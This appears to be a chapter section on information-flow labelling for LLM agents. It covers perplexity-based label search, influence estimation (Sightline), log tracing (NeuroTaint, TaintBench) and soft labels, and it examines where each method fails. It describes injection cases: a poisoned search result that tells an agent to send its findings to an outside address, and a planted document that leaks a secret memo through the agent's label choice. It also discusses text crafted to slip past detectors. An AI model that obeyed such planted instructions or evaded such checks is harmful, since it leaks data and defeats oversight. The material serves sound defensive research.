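Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed searching for a less restricted set of documents from which the model would have given nearly the same answer. They measure "nearly the same" by perplexity. A language model gives each token of an answer a probability, and perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. It is 1 when the model is certain of every token and rises as the answer becomes less likely. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens and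 a set of documents $S$,

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid S) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid S, y_{<i})\right)^{-1/n}.$$

If $C$ is the full set of documents, a smaller set $S$ passes when $\text{PPL}(y \mid S) - \text{PPL}(y \mid C) \leq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a tolerance the designer chooses.

Fourteen documents have 16,384 subsets, so testing them all would be slow. The system searches through labels instead. For each candidate label, it keeps every document whose label the candidate dominates and drops the rest. The whole procedure has four steps:

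1. Run the model on all the documents to get an answer.
2. Start from the join of all the labels and test the labels just below it. If a label passes, test the labels below that one. Stop where nothing lower passes.
3. Pick one of the lowest labels that passed, and run the model again on only the documents kept for that label.
4. Return the new answer with the new label, and discard the first answer.

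Suppose an officer asks her agent when and at which berth a supply ship will dock. The agent finds an Unclassified timetable with the date, a Confidential plan with the berth, and a Secret memo that repeats the date and describes the cargo. Given all three documents, the model answers that the ship docks on 9 May at berth 4. The table uses invented probabilities and a tolerance of 0.2.

| Candidate label | Documents kept | Mean probability per token | Perplexity | Increase | Result |
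|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | All three | 0.90 | 1.11 | | Starting point |
| Confidential | Timetable and berth plan | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.04 | Passes |
| Unclassified | Timetable | 0.45 | 2.22 | 1.11 | Fails |

The model would have to guess the berth without the berth plan, but removing the memo would barely affect its answer. The agent therefore writes its answer again using only the timetable and the plan, and labels it Confidential instead of Secret.

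The search is guaranteed to find every lowest label only if adding a document never makes the answer less likely. Irrelevant documents can distract a model, so in practice the search is a heuristic. It can also return several labels that don't dominate each other, so the application has to choose one.

For integrity labels, the method lets a trusted source in effect endorse untrusted information by repeating it. If an untrusted web page recommends a command and a trusted administrator later confirms it in writing, the administrator's message alone is enough to produce the answer, so the answer can be labelled trusted.

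### How often the search found a lighter label

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, on datasets they built. As a baseline, they asked the model which documents had influenced its answer, a method called introspection.

| Test | Measure | Search, small model | Search, large model | Introspection, small model | Introspection, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal records | Exactly the right labels | 85.9% | 85.9% | 1.6% | 12.7% |
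| Agent conversations | Labels improved, where possible | 85% | 95% | 45% | 80% |
| News articles | Labels improved, where possible | 56.7% | 39.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

They also tried the search on a different kind of model, which makes one prediction from the retrieved documents and another without them, then mixes the two. This version needs just one extra call to the language model, but it found the right labels for only 53 to 58 percent of the personal-records questions.

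The agent test had only 20 conversations in which a lighter label was possible, so 85 percent means 17 of them. In the other two tests, the search started from the correct answer in the dataset instead of an answer the model had written. The results also depended heavily on the tolerance, and the best value was much higher for the news articles than for the personal records. A company that deployed the method would have to find a good tolerance for its own documents.

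In the news test, even a perfect search could have found a label lighter than the join for only 647 of the 3,465 questions, or about 19 percent.

### What writing the answer again protects

The search can make mistakes, and an attacker can mislead it. With the small model, it left out a needed document in about 23 percent of the news questions where it lightened the label. But the second run of the model never receives the documents that the search dropped, so the new answer can't quote or paraphrase them, even when a mistake makes it worse.

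This protection depends on correct labels for everything in the second run. Siddiqui and colleagues count the model's earlier replies as documents, so a reply based on the memo needs the memo's label too. An attacker can keep the label restrictive by adding distracting text, but this doesn't give the attacker control of a trusted answer.

#### A leak through the choice of documents

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that the returned answer depends only on documents at or below its label. That is true of the second run, but the system chose the label while it still had the Secret memo.

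Suppose the memo instead says that a storm has delayed the ship until 12 May. The model's first answer gives the new date. The timetable and the berth plan make that answer very unlikely, so no lighter label passes and the answer stays Secret. A colleague with a Confidential clearance gets an answer only when the memo agrees with the timetable, so when she gets none, she can work out without reading the memo that it contradicts the timetable.

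This is the same kind of leak as in Austin and Flanagan's five-line program, where a label rose or stayed low depending on a secret. The colleague can see an Unclassified answer, a Confidential answer or nothing, so each question reveals at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits through the choice of label. An attacker could ask many questions, or plant an Unclassified document with an instruction to use the memo only if it mentions a particular fact.

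A designer can close this leak by fixing the label before the agent reads anything secret, as LIO's `toLabeled` does. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the search is then unnecessary, because the agent can retrieve only the documents that the label allows. They also compare their method with secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data for its level. If an agent always did this and gave each reader the version for her clearance, no choice would depend on the memo.

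The colleague would then get 9 May, the wrong date, with no hint that anything was missing. Setting the label in advance also doesn't help when nobody knows where an answer will go, as when someone forwards an email months later. In such cases, a small leak may be acceptable in exchange for a more useful label. FIDES already allows some leaks through an agent's choices, and Costa and colleagues wrote that their framework could include this method, but they left it out for simplicity.

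### Judging influence without a second run

Keeping the first answer and removing the labels of inputs that seem to have had no effect takes less computation. But the model wrote that answer with the secret in its context. If the estimate of which inputs had an effect is wrong, the answer may contain the secret under a label that lets unauthorized people read it.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how reliable such estimates are. They collected prompts from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and had a language model fill in plausible values. Three other language models then judged which inputs had visibly affected each output. The judges found no visible effect for only 12 to 14 percent of the inputs, so in most cases it was correct to include an input's label in the join.

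Removing one input at a time and checking whether the answer changes is unreliable when the prompt contains the same information twice. Suppose two Secret memos give the berth. If the system removes either memo, the model can still read the berth in the other, so the test finds that neither memo influenced the answer, and the berth loses its Secret label. When Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a value to a prompt, the removal test's score fell to between 54 and 69, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Siddiqui and colleagues' search avoids this mistake because it removes all the Secret documents together.

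Making a tiny change to an input and measuring the effect is an unreliable test of influence when the model is nearly certain of its answer. An input can settle a yes-or-no question so firmly that a tiny change has no measurable effect, even though the opposite input would have reversed the answer. Low attention doesn't prove that an input had no influence either, although attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Xu and colleagues proved that a model can give almost no attention to an input even when changing that input would flip the output.

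Their system, Sightline, therefore offers a statistical guarantee. It records how strongly the model attended to each input when producing the output, and a classifier trained on judged examples predicts which inputs the model used. The designers set the cutoff so that the system misses at most a chosen share of the inputs that mattered. With that share set at 1 percent, Sightline removed between 44 and 66 percent of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. That was 1.6 to 2.6 times as many as the best competing method removed.

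A 1 percent miss rate becomes a larger risk over a long task. If a secret passes through ten calls to a model, and each call independently has a 1 percent chance of losing its label, there is about a 10 percent chance that the label will be lost by the end.

The guarantee is also an average over calls that resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker's text might not resemble them. In Xu and colleagues' own agent test, no attack got past a policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels. That result is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

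### Tracing influence in an agent's log

NeuroTaint, the system presented in *Ghost in the Agent*, estimates influence after an agent has finished its work. It doesn't change labels or block calls, so a mistake misleads an auditor but doesn't release anything by itself. The user lists the tools that may return an attacker's text, called sources, and the tools with consequences, called sinks. For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint checks the log for signs that a source affected it:

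1. It adds a unique code to the text from each source it can modify, and looks for the code in the call.
2. It measures how much of the wording the source and the call share, which catches partial copying.
3. It compares their meaning, using numerical representations of the two texts, which catches paraphrases.
4. It repeats the comparison on small pieces of the source, so that one planted paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.
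5. If none of these checks finds anything, a language model judges whether the agent would have made the same call with a neutral placeholder in place of the source.

The fifth check covers cases where an attacker changes what the agent does without any text carrying over. In one example, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's findings to an outside address before running any code. NeuroTaint also records where saved notes came from, so it can link an agent's report to a confidential forecast the agent saved three days earlier.

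#### The TaintBench scenarios

To test this, the paper introduces TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios, with 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from a source should reach a sink or change the decision to use it. In the other half, the source shouldn't affect the sink, though the log may contain both. Two of TaintBench's developers reviewed every scenario and fixed the labels before comparing NeuroTaint with FIDES. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority result.

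| Scenario family | Scenarios | NeuroTaint errors | FIDES errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence present: misses** | | | |
| Exact code copied | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Wording copied | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Short string copied | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Fragments of a long source | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Carried to another session or agent | 30 | 2 | 25 |
| Source marked trusted or not labelled | 10 | 0 | 9 |
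| Decision changed, no content copied | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| Borderline changes of meaning | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **No influence: false alarms** | | | |
| Source and sink both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Sink text on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Facts the model already knew | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| **All** | **400** | **29** | **198** |

NeuroTaint did better overall but worse in two families of scenarios. It missed one of the three borderline cases, but three cases are too few to mean much. More seriously, it raised a false alarm in all 14 same-topic scenarios. These test whether a detector can tell influence from similarity, and NeuroTaint mostly measures similarity. They make up only 7 percent of the scenarios without influence, but the situation is probably much more common in real work, since an agent usually reads several documents on the topic it is writing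 about.

NeuroTaint's low number of false alarms elsewhere may be partly due to its settings. The paper gives a similarity threshold of 0.60 for ordinary comparisons but a much stricter 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If the scenarios without influence had their own threshold, NeuroTaint had an advantage that it wouldn't have on a real log, where nobody knows in advance which calls are safe.

The FIDES results are also hard to interpret. Forty of its 92 misses came from four frameworks in which it raised no alarms, which suggests a problem with the setup. FIDES also missed 23 of the 40 changed decisions, which a plain join over the context would have caught, because a join marks every call after a correctly labelled untrusted source as untrusted. The paper describes its FIDES baseline as looking for known paths between sources and sinks, so these results don't measure how well conservative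 labels catch influence.

The two systems performed almost identically on InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that measures whether an agent did something unsafe. NeuroTaint did better on the benchmark that its developers designed around the kinds of influence it tracks.

Using NeuroTaint to remove labels would also be risky. It missed 13 of the 200 real influences, and its threat model excludes deliberately disguised text, such as look-alike characters. The fifth check uses a language model to estimate what the agent would have done, and the confidence score comes from that same model. An attacker who knew about these checks could try to write text that changes the agent's behaviour without triggering any of them.

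### Soft labels

All of these methods classify an input as either having influenced the output or not. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests instead giving each output soft labels that estimate how much information it contains about each labelled input. The idea comes from quantitative information flow, a field that measures information leaks in bits.

If $X$ is a secret and $Y$ is an output, a common measure is

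$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the secret beforehand and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after someone sees the output. Suppose an employee's salary is in one of eight equally likely bands, which makes 3 bits of uncertainty. An answer that puts her in the upper four bands leaves 2 bits, so it reveals 1. A join would give that answer the full label of the salary file. A soft label would record 1 bit, and a policy could decide whether that is acceptable.

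The paper suggests this as a direction for research and doesn't specify a design. One difficulty is that the average leak can be small even when a rare outcome reveals the whole secret. If a secret PIN is one of 1,000 equally likely numbers, telling someone whether a single guess is right reveals about 0.011 bits on average, but confirming a correct guess reveals the whole PIN, about 10 bits.

Soft labels would also need a different rule for combining outputs. Taking the larger amount, as a join does with levels, would undercount the leak when two answers reveal different bits about the same salary. Adding the amounts is safer, but then the total rises with every answer. This would be another form of label creep, and an agent with a limited leakage budget would eventually have to stop answering, even if the questions were harmless.

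Someone also has to estimate the amounts. Geometric Information Flow, which Xu and colleagues compared with Sightline, already bounds the information that an output carries about tiny changes to an input. Its estimates shrink towards zero when the model is confident, even if the input decided the answer. Such confidence is common. In one model they tested, about one output in five left less than 1 percent of the probability for all other tokens combined. On the same collection of programs, when they calibrated the method to miss only 1 percent of real influences, it could remove at most 12 percent of the unnecessary labels.

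The position paper also suggests studying a model's internal workings to build a faithful step-by-step description of what it computes. Ordinary label rules could then apply to each step, as they do in a conventional program. Nobody has yet produced such a description for the kind of model that runs an agent.
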